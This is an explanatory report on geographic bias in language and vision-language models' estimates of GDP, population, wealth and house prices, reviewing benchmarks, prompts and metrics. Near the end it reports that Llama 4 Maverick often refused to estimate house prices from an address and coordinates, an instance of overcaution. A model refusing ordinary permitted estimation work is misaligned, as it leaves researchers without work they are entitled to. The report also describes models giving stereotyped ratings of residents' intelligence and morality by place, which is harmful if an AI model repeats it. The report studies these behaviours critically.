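# Geographic bias in language and multimodal models' estimates of poverty, GDP, population and house prices

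## What the models predict and what geographic bias means

Language models and vision-language models (language models that also take images as input) can estimate a place's GDP, population, poverty or house prices. A user supplies an address, coordinates, a satellite image, street photographs or a mixture of these, and the model returns a number. The quantity being estimated is the indicator, the area is the region, and the ground truth is the census, survey or gridded value that researchers score the estimate against. Estimates are more accurate for some parts of the world than for others, and some of the errors are consistently too high or too low. Both problems are called geographic bias.

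### The indicators and their ground truth

Studies differ in the data they use. *GeoLLM* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) uses only text, *CityLens* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses satellite and street images from 17 cities, and *Urban-R1* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) combines satellite images with addresses and coordinates.

| Indicator | Ground truth | Region | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
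| GDP | Global grid of 1 km cells | Area of one satellite image | Liu and colleagues |
| Population, worldwide | WorldPop grid of 1 km cells, averaged over each region | Area of 25 square kilometres | Manvi and colleagues (2023) |
| Population, US | Census Bureau | ZIP code area | Manvi and colleagues (2023) |
| Asset wealth | Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) | Survey cluster, roughly a village or neighbourhood | Manvi and colleagues (2023) |
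| House price, US | Zillow index of typical home values | Census tract | Liu and colleagues |
| House price, UK | Published dataset on English cities | Middle Layer Super Output Area, a census unit | Liu and colleagues |
| House price, China | Records from LianJia, a property platform | Area of one satellite image | Liu and colleagues |

Some of the "ground truth" data are themselves estimates. No statistical office measures GDP for each square kilometre, so a 1 km GDP grid is the output of a model, and a good score against it means agreement with that model. Much the same is true of gridded population in a country without a recent census.

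Wealth data come from household interviews, but their published locations are inexact. *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being* (Yeh, Perez and colleagues, 2020) measures wealth in the standard way. It computes the first principal component (the weighted sum that captures the most variation between households) of each household's answers about which assets it owns, then averages the result over each survey cluster. To protect privacy, the survey teams randomly shift the published coordinates by up to 2 km for urban clusters and 10 km for rural ones. A model may therefore be given one village's address or photograph and scored against another village's wealth.

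An asset index also differs from a poverty rate. Under the most common definition of poverty (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Poverty Mapping*), a household is poor if its income or consumption falls below a fixed line. In the few countries where Yeh and colleagues could compare the asset index with consumption, the index explained about half of the variation in log consumption. So a model can predict one of these measures well and the other only fairly well, and papers use "poverty" loosely for both.

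House prices have the narrowest geographic coverage. Manvi and colleagues (2023) used prices from the United States, Liu and colleagues from American, British and Chinese cities, and Wang and colleagues from New York, Melbourne and Singapore. None of the three studies includes house prices from Africa, India or South America.

### Why anyone wants such estimates

Governments use local population and poverty figures to decide where to build clinics, how many vaccines to order and which districts should get aid, but many don't have these figures. WorldPop, a University of Southampton research programme that maps populations, reports in *From Missing Censuses to Smarter Decisions* (2026) that around a third of the world's population went uncounted in the most recent census round. UNFPA (2026), the United Nations population agency, dates that round to 2015–2024. Angola, for example, went 44 years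 between censuses while its population grew from 5.6 million to 24.3 million and a civil war displaced millions of people (commentary in *Science*, 2016). The Democratic Republic of the Congo had donor money for its second census by July 2026 but had not begun fieldwork, according to Intelpoint's *Twelve African countries have gone at least a decade without completing a* (2026).

Surveys fill some of the gap, but slowly. The DHS programme has run more than 400 surveys in more than 90 low- and middle-income countries since 1984, and Tan and colleagues estimate that an annual survey in one country costs $1.5 to 2 million. Yeh and colleagues calculated in 2020 that, at the survey rates at the time, a given African household would appear in a survey of living standards less than once every thousand years. Satellites, by contrast, capture a cloud-free image of the household's location at least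 once a week on average.

Other methods can also produce these estimates, and for population they are a more obvious choice than language models. WorldPop's *New Ways to Count Populations When the Census Falls Short* (2026) describes statistical models that combine small local surveys with satellite maps of buildings. These models produce estimates at scales as small as 100 metres, with a stated range of uncertainty, and Burkina Faso, Mali, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan and Colombia have already used them. Language models are appealing because they need little or no local data and can be asked to estimate any indicator.

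The places that most need estimates tend to have the least ground-truth data, so errors there are also the hardest to detect. Liu and colleagues had to leave cities in the Global South out of several tasks, including public transport use and mental health, because there wasn't enough good data to score against.

### From night lights to vision-language models

Economists were already using satellite measurements of brightness at night as a rough but globally available proxy for economic activity. This proxy works badly among the very poor, because villages near and below the poverty line are nearly all dark. It also does not reliably distinguish a poor, crowded area from a rich, sparsely settled one.

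Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*, found a way around the weakness. ("Predict", in their usage, means to estimate something nobody has directly observed; it has nothing to do with the future.) Their obstacle was that a survey typically covers only hundreds of locations, far too few to train an image-recognition network from scratch. So they proceeded in steps:

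1. They took a network that had already learned to sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 categories.
2. They trained it further to guess night-time brightness from daytime satellite images, a task with a huge supply of examples. In the process it learned to pick out roads, urban areas, water and farmland.
3. They fed those visual features into a simple regression on the survey data, to estimate consumption and wealth.

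The method explained 37 to 55% of the variation in household consumption across four African countries, and 55 to 75% of the variation in asset wealth across five. Among clusters below the poverty line, it outperformed night lights alone in 81% of trials, though by a small margin.

Four years later Yeh and colleagues scaled this up to 19,669 villages in 23 African countries, using free public imagery. Their model explained about 70% of the variation in village wealth in countries absent from its training data, though more by separating richer villages from poorer ones than by separating the poor from the nearly poor. It explained only 15 to 17% of the change in a village's asset wealth between surveys, partly because the changes were small and the surveys were noisy.

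Work with language models began in 2023. Manvi and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model trained on a large part of the internet must have learned a lot about places, and they drew on that knowledge by adding map data to the question. Their version of GPT-3.5, trained on 10,000 survey clusters, explained 72% of the variation in asset wealth in Africa without using images. They compared this with 56 to 71% for earlier satellite methods. The margin means little, because about 3,700 of the training clusters were African, while the 70% reported by Yeh and colleagues is for countries their model had no training data from.

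That study used fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on examples of the task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given correct answers. Manvi and colleagues (2023) got better results with one of their models, Llama 2, by also training it to reproduce the text of the question. Zero-shot use means asking for an estimate without training the model on the task. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) chose it in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* because fine-tuning might add biases or hide existing ones. From 2024, researchers also used vision-language models, first to write captions of city images for other models to learn from, and later to make the estimates themselves. Wang and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers, a formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more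 likely.

### The scale from 0.0 to 9.9

Most of these studies do not ask for dollars or people. They ask for a rating between 0.0 and 9.9.

Because a language model writes text and does not compute a continuous quantity, Manvi and colleagues (2023) turned the task into a choice among 100 labels, from 0.0 to 9.9. They found that this fine scale worked better than a coarse one such as 1 to 5. If an indicator's values were already spread fairly evenly, they rescaled and rounded them. If not, they sorted the regions into 100 bins with the same number of regions in each and labelled the bins in order. Under the second method, a 9.0 shows only that a region outranks about 90% of the others in the dataset, not what its original value was.

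A fine-tuned model learns from examples what a rating such as 5.1 means, but a zero-shot model gets no examples. Its ratings may cluster together or be too high overall and still put places in a sensible order. Manvi and colleagues (2024) therefore compared ranks rather than ratings.

Liu and colleagues asked vision-language models for both ratings and actual values. The models' estimates of GDP and population tended to be better as ratings, but their estimates of house prices were better as actual prices, possibly because the models contain some information about home prices in each city.

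### Reading ρ and R²

Spearman correlation, written ρ, measures order. It replaces each estimate and each true value by its rank and then correlates the ranks:

$$\rho(x,y)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R(x),R(y))}{\sigma_{R(x)}\,\sigma_{R(y)}}$$

Here *x* stands for the estimates, *y* for the ground truth, *R* for the rank, Cov for the covariance and σ for the standard deviation. A ρ of 1 means the estimates put places in the same order as the ground truth, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed. Manvi and colleagues (2024) found a ρ of 0.76 for GPT-4 Turbo's zero-shot ratings of population density around the world.

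R² measures how close the values are:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the squared errors of the estimates ŷ. The bottom is the sum of the squared errors from guessing the true average ȳ every time. A perfect model scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. A negative R², which is common in this field, means that the model did worse than guessing the average. On house prices, Wang and colleagues measured an R² of −1.044 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so its squared errors were about twice as large as those from guessing the average.

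ρ and R² can disagree sharply. In the same tests, the open model InternVL2.5-26B ranked regions by population quite well (ρ = 0.741), but its population estimates were too inaccurate to use (R² = −0.160). The "variation explained" in the satellite studies and in *GeoLLM* is a third statistic, the squared Pearson correlation r². It doesn't penalize estimates that are all too high or too low by the same amount, and it cannot go negative, so an r² of 0.7 is easier to reach than an R² of 0.7.

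### Three meanings of geographic bias

Manvi and colleagues (2024) define geographic bias broadly, as "systemic errors in geospatial predictions". Papers use the term for at least three different things.

One form of geographic bias is an accuracy gap, where estimates are worse in some places than in others. On the GDP task, Liu and colleagues found an R² of 0.399 for six cities in the Global North and 0.168 for seven in the Global South. The grouping is crude, since it puts Shanghai and Moscow together with Nairobi. When Google's Gemma3-12B scored the street images and a regression turned those scores into GDP, the estimates for Shanghai and São Paulo were among the best, while Mumbai and Moscow had R² values near or below zero. The gap in these data only loosely follows the divide between rich and poor countries.

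Geographic bias can also mean directional error, where a model consistently puts one place too high or too low. Manvi and colleagues (2024) found that five language models commonly ranked locations in Africa and India too low for population density, although the same models could give the populations of these areas when asked. The models also ranked less developed areas too high for the share of land with buildings on it. The paper describes such errors on factual topics as systematic but not severe. For GDP, Wang and colleagues show a map on which GPT-4o overestimates Europe and underestimates Africa, but they give no figure for the size of the error.

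These measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose three districts have true values of 2, 4 and 6. A model that answers 1, 3 and 5 ranks them correctly (ρ = 1, R² = 0.625) but is too low every time. A model that answers 4, 2 and 6 has errors that average zero, but its ρ is only 0.5 and its R² is 0. An aid agency would prefer the first model for comparing these districts with each other, but might well prefer the second for comparing them with districts in another country.

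Papers do not always distinguish between ordering regions correctly and estimating their values without bias. Wang and colleagues use ρ as their measure of geographic bias and count a higher ρ as less bias. Their evidence that their method mitigates bias is mostly that it orders regions better, including regions left out of training. This improvement is useful, but it does not show that the models stopped underestimating Africa's GDP.

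The third meaning of geographic bias is stereotyping people by where they live. Manvi and colleagues (2024) also asked the models to rate the average attractiveness, morality, intelligence, likability and work ethic of residents around the world. These ratings have no ground truth, so the researchers counted a model as unbiased if it gave every place the same rating, answered at random or refused. Instead, the ratings rose with the infant survival rate, a proxy for living standards, with a ρ of up to 0.70. The models' ordinary answers hid some of this bias. GPT-4 Turbo's morality ratings had a ρ of only 0.10 with infant survival, but 0.55 once the researchers averaged over the probabilities the model gave to each possible first digit. A model could produce such stereotypes and still estimate GDP accurately. This report is mainly about accuracy gaps and directional errors, which researchers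 can check against a census or survey where one exists.

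## Estimates from place names and coordinates

Without an image, a language model has only the text of the prompt, such as coordinates, an address or the names of nearby places, and what it learned in training. Its results in these tests therefore depend on both how much it learned about a place and how well the prompt draws out that knowledge.

### One GeoLLM prompt

Manvi and colleagues (2023) built their prompts from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit. One of the prompts describes a survey cluster in Kaduna State, Nigeria. It contains:

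- the coordinates, 9.63708 and 8.48625, always to five decimal places
- the address, which software looks up from the coordinates: Manchok, Kaura, Kaduna, Nigeria
- the ten nearest named places within 100 km, each with a distance and one of eight compass directions (Manchok is 4.7 km to the north-east, Jankasa 9.1 km to the north, Kagoro 12.0 km to the west)
- the indicator, asset wealth
- the scale, 0.0 to 9.9

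The correct answer is 2.1. In testing, the model receives the prompt without this answer and generates three tokens (the units of text a model processes): a digit, a decimal point and another digit.

Coordinates are of little use by themselves, and an "estimate from coordinates" relies mostly on the place names that a map attaches to them. For a point on 6th Avenue in Manhattan with a correct population density rating of 9.0, GPT-3.5 predicted 5.2 when fine-tuned on coordinates alone and 9.0 when fine-tuned on full prompts, which also included the address and nearby places. Across 2,000 test locations worldwide, GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 1,000 examples reached an r² of 0.22 from coordinates alone, 0.57 from the address alone, 0.65 from the nearby places alone and 0.73 from all three together. Removing the coordinates from the full prompt lowered r² by only 0.01. Llama 2 had an r² of 0.00 from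 coordinates alone.

### What fine-tuning achieved

A good score doesn't prove that the model knew anything about a place, since nearby places tend to resemble each other. Manvi and colleagues (2023) therefore included a baseline that simply averages the five nearest training examples, and another that uses satellite images of lights at night. These are the r² values with 1,000 training examples:

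| Indicator | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | Five nearest examples | Night lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population density, worldwide | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Asset wealth, survey countries | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Population, US ZIP code areas | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Mean income, US ZIP code areas | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Home value, US ZIP code areas | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

The language model outperforms night lights most at estimating American incomes and home values, which night lights barely predict. Its advantage is modest for population density worldwide.

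More training examples improved both GPT-3.5 and the simple baseline, because a denser training set leaves every test village closer to one with a known answer. With 10,000 examples, GPT-3.5 reached 0.75 on asset wealth and the average of five neighbours reached 0.59. The researchers split their data at random, so these scores show how well the method fills gaps between surveyed villages. They are much weaker evidence of how well it would work in a country that has had no survey.

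Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 10,000 examples cost about $33 and produced more accurate estimates of population density than putting the ten nearest training examples in the prompt. On a smaller test of 200 locations, the fine-tuned model reached an r² of 0.80. With the ten examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning reached 0.53 and GPT-4 reached 0.63.

Manvi and colleagues (2023) judged accuracy to be remarkably consistent across countries and continents, mainly from maps of the errors. GPT-3.5 tended to do badly where the baselines did badly, which they noted and which suggests that some places are hard to estimate. Their one numerical check split the test locations at the median. For population density, the average error on the ten-point scale was 0.94 in the denser half and 1.09 in the less dense half. For asset wealth, it was 0.88 in the richer half and 0.98 in the poorer half. Errors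 were therefore 16% larger in less dense places and 11% larger in poorer ones, a real but not large gap. The check didn't report continents separately, and the model had trained on thousands of examples from the same poor countries it was tested on.

### Zero-shot ratings and the expected value

Manvi and colleagues (2024) used the GeoLLM prompt without fine-tuning the models. The models mostly failed to answer until the researchers added three sentences to the prompt, explaining that the location was drawn at random from all populated places on Earth, that the rating should be relative to all of those places, and that the reply must follow a fixed format.

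There are two ways to read off a rating. The simple one takes the most probable answer. The other uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible first digit, and computes their expected value:

$$\hat{v}=\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,p(d)$$

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 to a first digit of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.2 to 8. The most probable digit is 7, and the expected value is 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.9. If the probabilities for a second place are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the most probable digit is again 7, but the expected value is 7.3, so the two places no longer tie. The study scores the order of places, so breaking ties this way raises the score. For GPT-4 Turbo on population density, it raised ρ from 0.76 to 0.84. The method needs the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

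The test covered 2,000 locations, spread across the globe but weighted towards populated places. Five models rated them: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B. The six factual topics were infant mortality, population density, the share of land with buildings on it, night-time light, temperature and rainfall. With ordinary answers, ρ ranged from 0.41 (Mixtral and Llama 2 on built-up land) to 0.83 (GPT-4 Turbo on infant mortality). With expected values, the highest ρ was 0.89, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on temperature.

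Zero-shot prompting came surprisingly close to fine-tuning at estimating population density. GPT-3.5 Turbo's zero-shot expected values had an r² of 0.62, about the same as the version fine-tuned on 100 examples (0.61). GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.70, just short of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 1,000 examples.

The remaining errors clustered geographically. The models ranked Africa and India too low for population density, less developed regions too high for built-up land, and South and South-East Asia too low for infant mortality. Not all of these errors count against poor regions, because ranking a place too low for infant mortality makes it look better off than it is. The maps also show only errors in rank. If some places rank too low, others must rank too high, so the maps can't show whether a model underestimates India's population density or overestimates it everywhere else. Manvi and colleagues (2024)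 did not quantify the error for any region.

### Asking for the actual statistics of countries

Ratings avoid the question of whether a model can produce the right number. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked for numbers outright. They took 11 indicators from the World Bank, including population, GDP, unemployment and access to electricity, with data for about 200 countries each. This made 2,225 questions, which they put to 20 models from 2023. The ground truth was the average of the last three years of data, and the error was

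$$\frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}$$

where *a* is the model's answer and *b* the true value. An answer of half the true value scores 0.5, and so does an answer of twice the true value.

| Group of countries | Average error |
|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High income | 0.346 |
| Low income | 0.480 |

The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the largest were all low-income. Errors differed nearly threefold between the two groups. Each of the 20 models had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions, and the worst region was Sub-Saharan Africa for three quarters of the models.

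Part of this gap may come from how error is measured. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so an answer of 100% is almost always right there, while the figure varies widely among poor countries. Emissions per person are close to zero in the poorest countries, so a small absolute error there is a large relative error, and emissions were among the indicators with the widest gaps. These effects probably don't explain the whole gap, because the order of the income groups was much the same across indicators.

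Moayeri and colleagues could not explain the pattern by the size of countries or their economies, since neither population nor total GDP correlated much with error. GDP per worker correlated somewhat more strongly (−0.40). They suspected that differences in the amount of training text were responsible, but noted that the World Bank publishes these figures for nearly all countries and that the models had probably seen its data. The 650 answers that cited the World Bank were no more accurate than the rest.

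An easy remedy for national statistics is to look them up. When a Cohere model could search the internet before answering, its average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231 and its gap between income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Searching doesn't help with a village or district for which nobody has published a figure.

Two studies found similar gaps on related tasks. *ListQA* (2026), which tests recall of lists of facts from Wikipedia, found the lowest scores on African and Asian content across all the model families and sizes it covered. South American content scored among the highest, so the differences don't follow a simple split between rich and poor regions. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that models estimated public opinion more accurately in countries with higher GDP per capita, but GDP per capita explained only 11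 to 27% of the variation in error, depending on the model.

### Economic knowledge in a model's internal states

A model may give a wrong answer because it has no information about a place, or because its answer doesn't reflect the information it has. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) tried to distinguish these cases in *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England working paper. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The paper's main model, Llama 3 8B, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

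The procedure was as follows:

1. Give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was".
2. Record the hidden state of the last token at the 25th layer.
3. Fit a ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small, from these numbers to the true values for some of the counties.
4. Apply the regression to counties in states that were absent from step 3, and compare the result with the number the model writes when it completes the sentence.

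The researchers did the same for districts in the UK and Germany and for regions of the EU. These are some of the ρ values:

| Indicator | Written answer | Regression on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Income per person, US counties | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| GDP per person, US counties | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Average house price, UK districts | 0.94 | 0.94 |
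| GDP per person, German districts | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| GDP per person, EU regions | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Risk-of-poverty rate, EU regions | 0.51 | 0.55 |

For well-known statistics, the written answers were at least as accurate as the regression on hidden states, and Llama 3 reproduced the exact population of many large counties. For obscure statistics, the regression was much more accurate. Except for population, the written answers also clustered on a few values, even within one state, while the regression's estimates did not. In most of the larger states, the regression also ranked counties better than the written answers did, again except for population, so it captured more than the difference between rich and poor states.

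The regression was trained on true values and the written answers were not, so some of its advantage surely came from those labels rather than from the hidden states. But with just 25 labelled places, the regression already beat the written answers by 0.05 on average. Buckmann and colleagues also trained a small neural network without any true values for the target indicator. It learned from the true values of other indicators and from the model's own unreliable answers for the target, and it still beat those answers by about 0.07 on average. This is fairly good evidence that the hidden states contain regional information missing from the written answers.

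Letting a model reason at length did not reliably recover that information. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, against 8 for the model it was built from, but was not consistently more accurate. It was much more accurate, however, on the three county indicators where the original model was worst.

In another test, closer to how a statistical office might use the method, the researchers fitted the regression to state-level figures and applied it to counties. It was more accurate than the written answers on most indicators, but for population it did worse than random guessing, perhaps because states and counties differ so much in size.

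All these regions are in the United States and Europe. The paper has no data on whether a model's hidden states contain equally good information about districts in Nigeria or Bangladesh, which is the more important question for geographic bias. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which the leading companies don't offer for their proprietary models.

### The same 2,000 locations in 2026

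*Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) tests newer systems on the locations and topics of the 2024 study. Its benchmark, GeoDecisions, is for decision models, which assign a probability to each option on a list instead of writing text. The options were the 100 ratings from 0.0 to 9.9, and each estimate was their probability-weighted average. Four of the six models have public weights; GPT-6 Luna and Jev-1.14 do not. Each model rated every location three times: from coordinates alone, from the address alone and from the full GeoLLM prompt.

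The first column of figures below gives GPT-4 Turbo's expected-value results from Manvi and colleagues (2024). The other two columns give the range of ρ across the six decision models.

| Topic | GPT-4 Turbo, full prompt | 2026 models, coordinates only | 2026 models, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant mortality | 0.85 | 0.69–0.84 | 0.71–0.93 |
| Population density | 0.84 | 0.34–0.70 | 0.72–0.83 |
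| Built-up land | 0.78 | 0.24–0.67 | 0.72–0.78 |
| Night-time light | 0.82 | 0.23–0.70 | 0.80–0.88 |
| Temperature | 0.86 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.90–0.97 |
| Rainfall | 0.84 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.89–0.94 |

Coordinates alone are now enough for models to estimate things that change gradually across a continent, such as temperature, and also infant mortality. Five of the six models still needed place names to estimate population density and buildings, which can change completely within a few kilometres. The exception was GPT-6 Luna, which reached a ρ of about 0.7 from coordinates alone, so the weakness that GeoLLM worked around in 2023 may be fading.

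With the full prompt, the results for population density and built-up land were no better than GPT-4 Turbo's two years earlier. This shows that newer models are not automatically better at this task, but it was not a test of the strongest systems of 2026, because the open decision models derive from fairly small language models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. On infant mortality, GPT-6 Luna reached only 0.71 with the full prompt and 0.59 with the address, well below GPT-4 Turbo.

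The regions in these tests may be larger than the 25 square kilometres described in the 2023 and 2024 papers. Wongso and colleagues, who checked that their ground truth matched GeoLLM's, averaged or summed over windows about 25 km on each side, or some 600 square kilometres. If the earlier studies did the same, their scores are for areas the size of a city and its surroundings.

To find out where the knowledge came from, Wongso and colleagues ran the same tests on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, the language models from which the open decision models derive. Converting them into decision models improved estimates of temperature, rainfall and infant mortality from coordinates alone, but made almost no difference when the prompt contained place names. Most of the geographic knowledge came from the original training.

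The 2,000 location descriptions have been public since 2024, so the newer models might have memorized them. To test this, Wongso and colleagues asked the two closed models to pick the original description out of four near-identical versions, using both the published descriptions and others that had never been published. GPT-6 Luna picked the original 47.2% of the time in both cases. Jev-1.14 picked it more often for the published descriptions (38.5% against 31.0%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

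The study reports only worldwide correlations for factual topics. It measures how errors cluster geographically in image classification but not in the ratings, so it doesn't show whether current models still rank Africa and India too low for population density.

Bias in the ratings of residents has persisted. In 2024, Manvi and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 whether to go to Africa or Europe for various purposes. It chose Africa all 30 times for safaris, wildlife and deserts, and never in 50 tries for meeting likable, attractive, moral, intelligent or hard-working people. All six decision models in GeoDecisions rated residents' intelligence and morality lower in places with higher infant mortality, with every form of prompt. GPT-6 Luna looks nearly unbiased on a score that accounts for the spread of the ratings, because it rates almost every place at about 5.0 for intelligence. However, the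 tiny differences between its ratings still correlate with infant mortality (ρ = −0.62 in a test on 500 locations when the model saw the address).

Wongso and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no further training of the decision model. A separate model, already trained on locations, estimates how likely each label is at a given place. Multiplying these probabilities by the decision model's own gives a combined estimate. This raised the open models' accuracy by 25 to 27 percentage points on one set of species photographs and by 4 to 6 on satellite images of land use, but it didn't help on everyday photographs. The researchers did not try it on the location ratings because that would have required training a location model on the ground truth for each topic. There is no evidence yet that it improves estimates of population, wealth or other socioeconomic indicators.

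### Neighbourhoods within one city

Ranking 2,000 places across the world is in one respect easier than ranking neighbourhoods within one city, because the differences are much larger. *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* (2026) tested zero-shot income estimates in three cities. GPT-5.4 correctly located the broad rich and poor areas, but it gave neighbouring census areas similar values and missed much of the variation between them. Adding data on people's movements to the prompt raised ρ by at most 0.065.

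Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, looked more closely at Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. They gave models a census tract's code, description and land area, along with a point inside it, and asked for its population and median income. At low reasoning effort, the typical error for population across 30 tracts was 15.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 16.7% for Grok 4.7, while the older GPT-4.1 had a typical error of 25.4%. Higher reasoning effort did not clearly help. No tract answer from GPT-6.1 Sol or Grok 4.7 exactly matched a published figure, so the models were estimating rather than recalling the figures.

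Simple regressions on land area and location, fitted to the rest of the county, did about as well (15.0 to 23.0% error) as the language model, which had an error of 15%. The language model has the advantage of not needing such local data. These results don't show how well it would do in a city with far less written about it than Chicago.

The models also pulled their estimates towards a typical population. When one block group (a subdivision of a tract) had ten times the population of another, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates differed by a factor of about four and Grok 4.7's by a factor of 2.2. Estimates were therefore too low for populous areas and too high for thinly populated ones. This error is directional, but it is tied to a place's population and not to its region. Shah and colleagues note that it is a sound response to uncertainty, and their regressions did the same. It distorts rankings less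 than it distorts the estimates themselves.

The models' estimates for the block groups in a census tract also don't add up to their estimates for the whole tract. When the models were asked about each separately, the block-group total typically differed from the tract estimate by 12.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12.6% for Grok 4.7. In the worst cases, the total exceeded the tract estimate by 42% and 78%, respectively. A follow-up with 300 tracts included some that consist of a single block group, so both names refer to the same land. Three GPT models gave estimates 17 to 29% lower when the prompt called the area a block group instead of a tract.

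Adding up such estimates for a district therefore gives different totals depending on the units used. Averaging a tract's own estimate with the sum of the estimates for its parts removes this contradiction, and in this study it also made the tract estimates more accurate for every model tested.

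## Estimates from satellite and street images

Images can show the houses, cars and trees on a street that nobody has written about. The largest test of whether vision-language models can turn images into estimates is CityLens, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It tests 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on 17 cities across six continents. Its 11 indicators include GDP, population, house price, violent crime, life expectancy and the share of commuters who drive.

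### Three ways to get a number out of the images

The benchmark provides one satellite image and ten street images for each region. The satellite image is 256 pixels wide at about 4.7 metres per pixel, so it covers an area about 1.2 km across, and a car takes up roughly one pixel. The street images come from Baidu Maps for Beijing and Shanghai, and from Google Street View elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues tried three methods, the simplest of which is to ask the model for the value. Their prompt gives the model a role, such as a socioeconomic data analyst in Cape Town, lists things to look for (buildings, roads, traffic, greenery) and requests an estimate. In the second method, they use almost the same prompt but request a rating from 0.0 to 9.9. The prompt doesn't define the ends of the scale, so a 7 could mean rich for Cape Town or rich for the world.

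In the third method, the model scores visible features instead of estimating the indicator. It rates each street image from 0.0 to 9.9 on 13 features: people, bicycles, heavy vehicles, light vehicles, façades, windows, road, pavement, street furniture, trees, grass and shrubs, sky, and other nature. The researchers average these scores over the ten images, then fit a lasso regression (a linear regression that drops weak predictors) to the ground truth for four fifths of the regions. They test it on the remaining fifth, and repeat this with a different fifth each time until they have tested every region.

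This regression gets neither the satellite image nor the name of the city, so its accuracy has to come from how the streets look. The other two methods give the model both, and it can use what it learned about the city from text.

Direct estimates vary a lot between models. In one San Francisco census tract, the share of residents with a bachelor's degree was 0.62. Gemma3-12B estimated 0.62, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.58, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.32 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.27. Gemma3-4B gave 3.2, which is impossible for a share.

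### Scores for GDP, population and house price

These are the R² values for the regression method, next to those of two older specialised models, UrbanCLIP and UrbanVLP:

| Indicator | Mean of the 17 models | Best of the 17 models | UrbanCLIP | UrbanVLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.43 | 0.517 (Qwen2.5-VL-32B) | 0.450 | 0.717 |
| Population | 0.28 | 0.366 (Mistral Small 3.1) | 0.030 | 0.132 |
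| House price | 0.15 | 0.243 (GPT-4.1 mini) | 0.316 | 0.559 |

Larger models were not reliably better. Gemma3-27B scored 0.463 on GDP, slightly below the 12B version's 0.484. A more flexible regression didn't reliably help either. A random forest raised Gemma3-27B's GDP score to 0.563 but lowered its population score from 0.324 to 0.234. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is the 13 scores, which leave out too much of what is in the images. In a small test on population, they had a model describe the street images in words and fitted the regression to a numerical encoding of those descriptions, which raised R² from 0.25 to 0.35. However, the prompt for the descriptions included the city and the coordinates, so some of the gain may have come from the location rather than the images.

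The results were much worse without a regression. In the same test, ratings had an R² of −0.157 and direct answers scored below −0.5. Most scores for these two methods were low or negative across the benchmark. Liu, Pang and colleagues (2026) found the same in *CityRiSE*, a later project that trains a model on CityLens data. They tested four general models, which answered on a scale of 1 to 10. In ten cities, the models' R² for GDP and population ranged from −0.22 to −0.94.

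The comparison favors the regression, though, because it is fitted to the true values for most of the regions. That gives it their average, so it is unlikely to do much worse than predicting the average everywhere. A zero-shot model isn't given the average, so it can score badly even if it orders the regions well. CityLens reports R² and a normalized error but not ρ, which would show how well such a model ordered them.

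### Answers that collapse to a city average

The direct answers and ratings often clustered around one value for the whole city or covered only a narrow range. Similarly, in the text-only tests, GPT-5.4 gave neighbouring census areas nearly the same income. If a model can infer little from the images, the city name in the prompt is the best information it has.

On house prices, Llama 4 Maverick's direct answers reached an R² of 0.795, while the regression on its feature scores reached 0.233. The gap may partly reflect price differences between cities, because the task pools regions from eight American, British and Chinese cities, and prices in San Francisco are several times those in Liverpool. A model that gave every tract in San Francisco one price and every area of Liverpool another could score well on the pooled data without distinguishing neighbourhoods within either city. The regression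 can't do this because its inputs don't identify the city.

Llama 4 Maverick's house price estimates kept improving as Liu and colleagues raised the number of street images per region from 1 to 5, 10, 15 and then 20, so the images contributed something. Testing the model with only the address and coordinates would have shown how well it could do without images, but when they tried this, it often refused to answer and sometimes suggested a local housing website instead. It therefore remains unclear how much of the 0.795 comes from the images.

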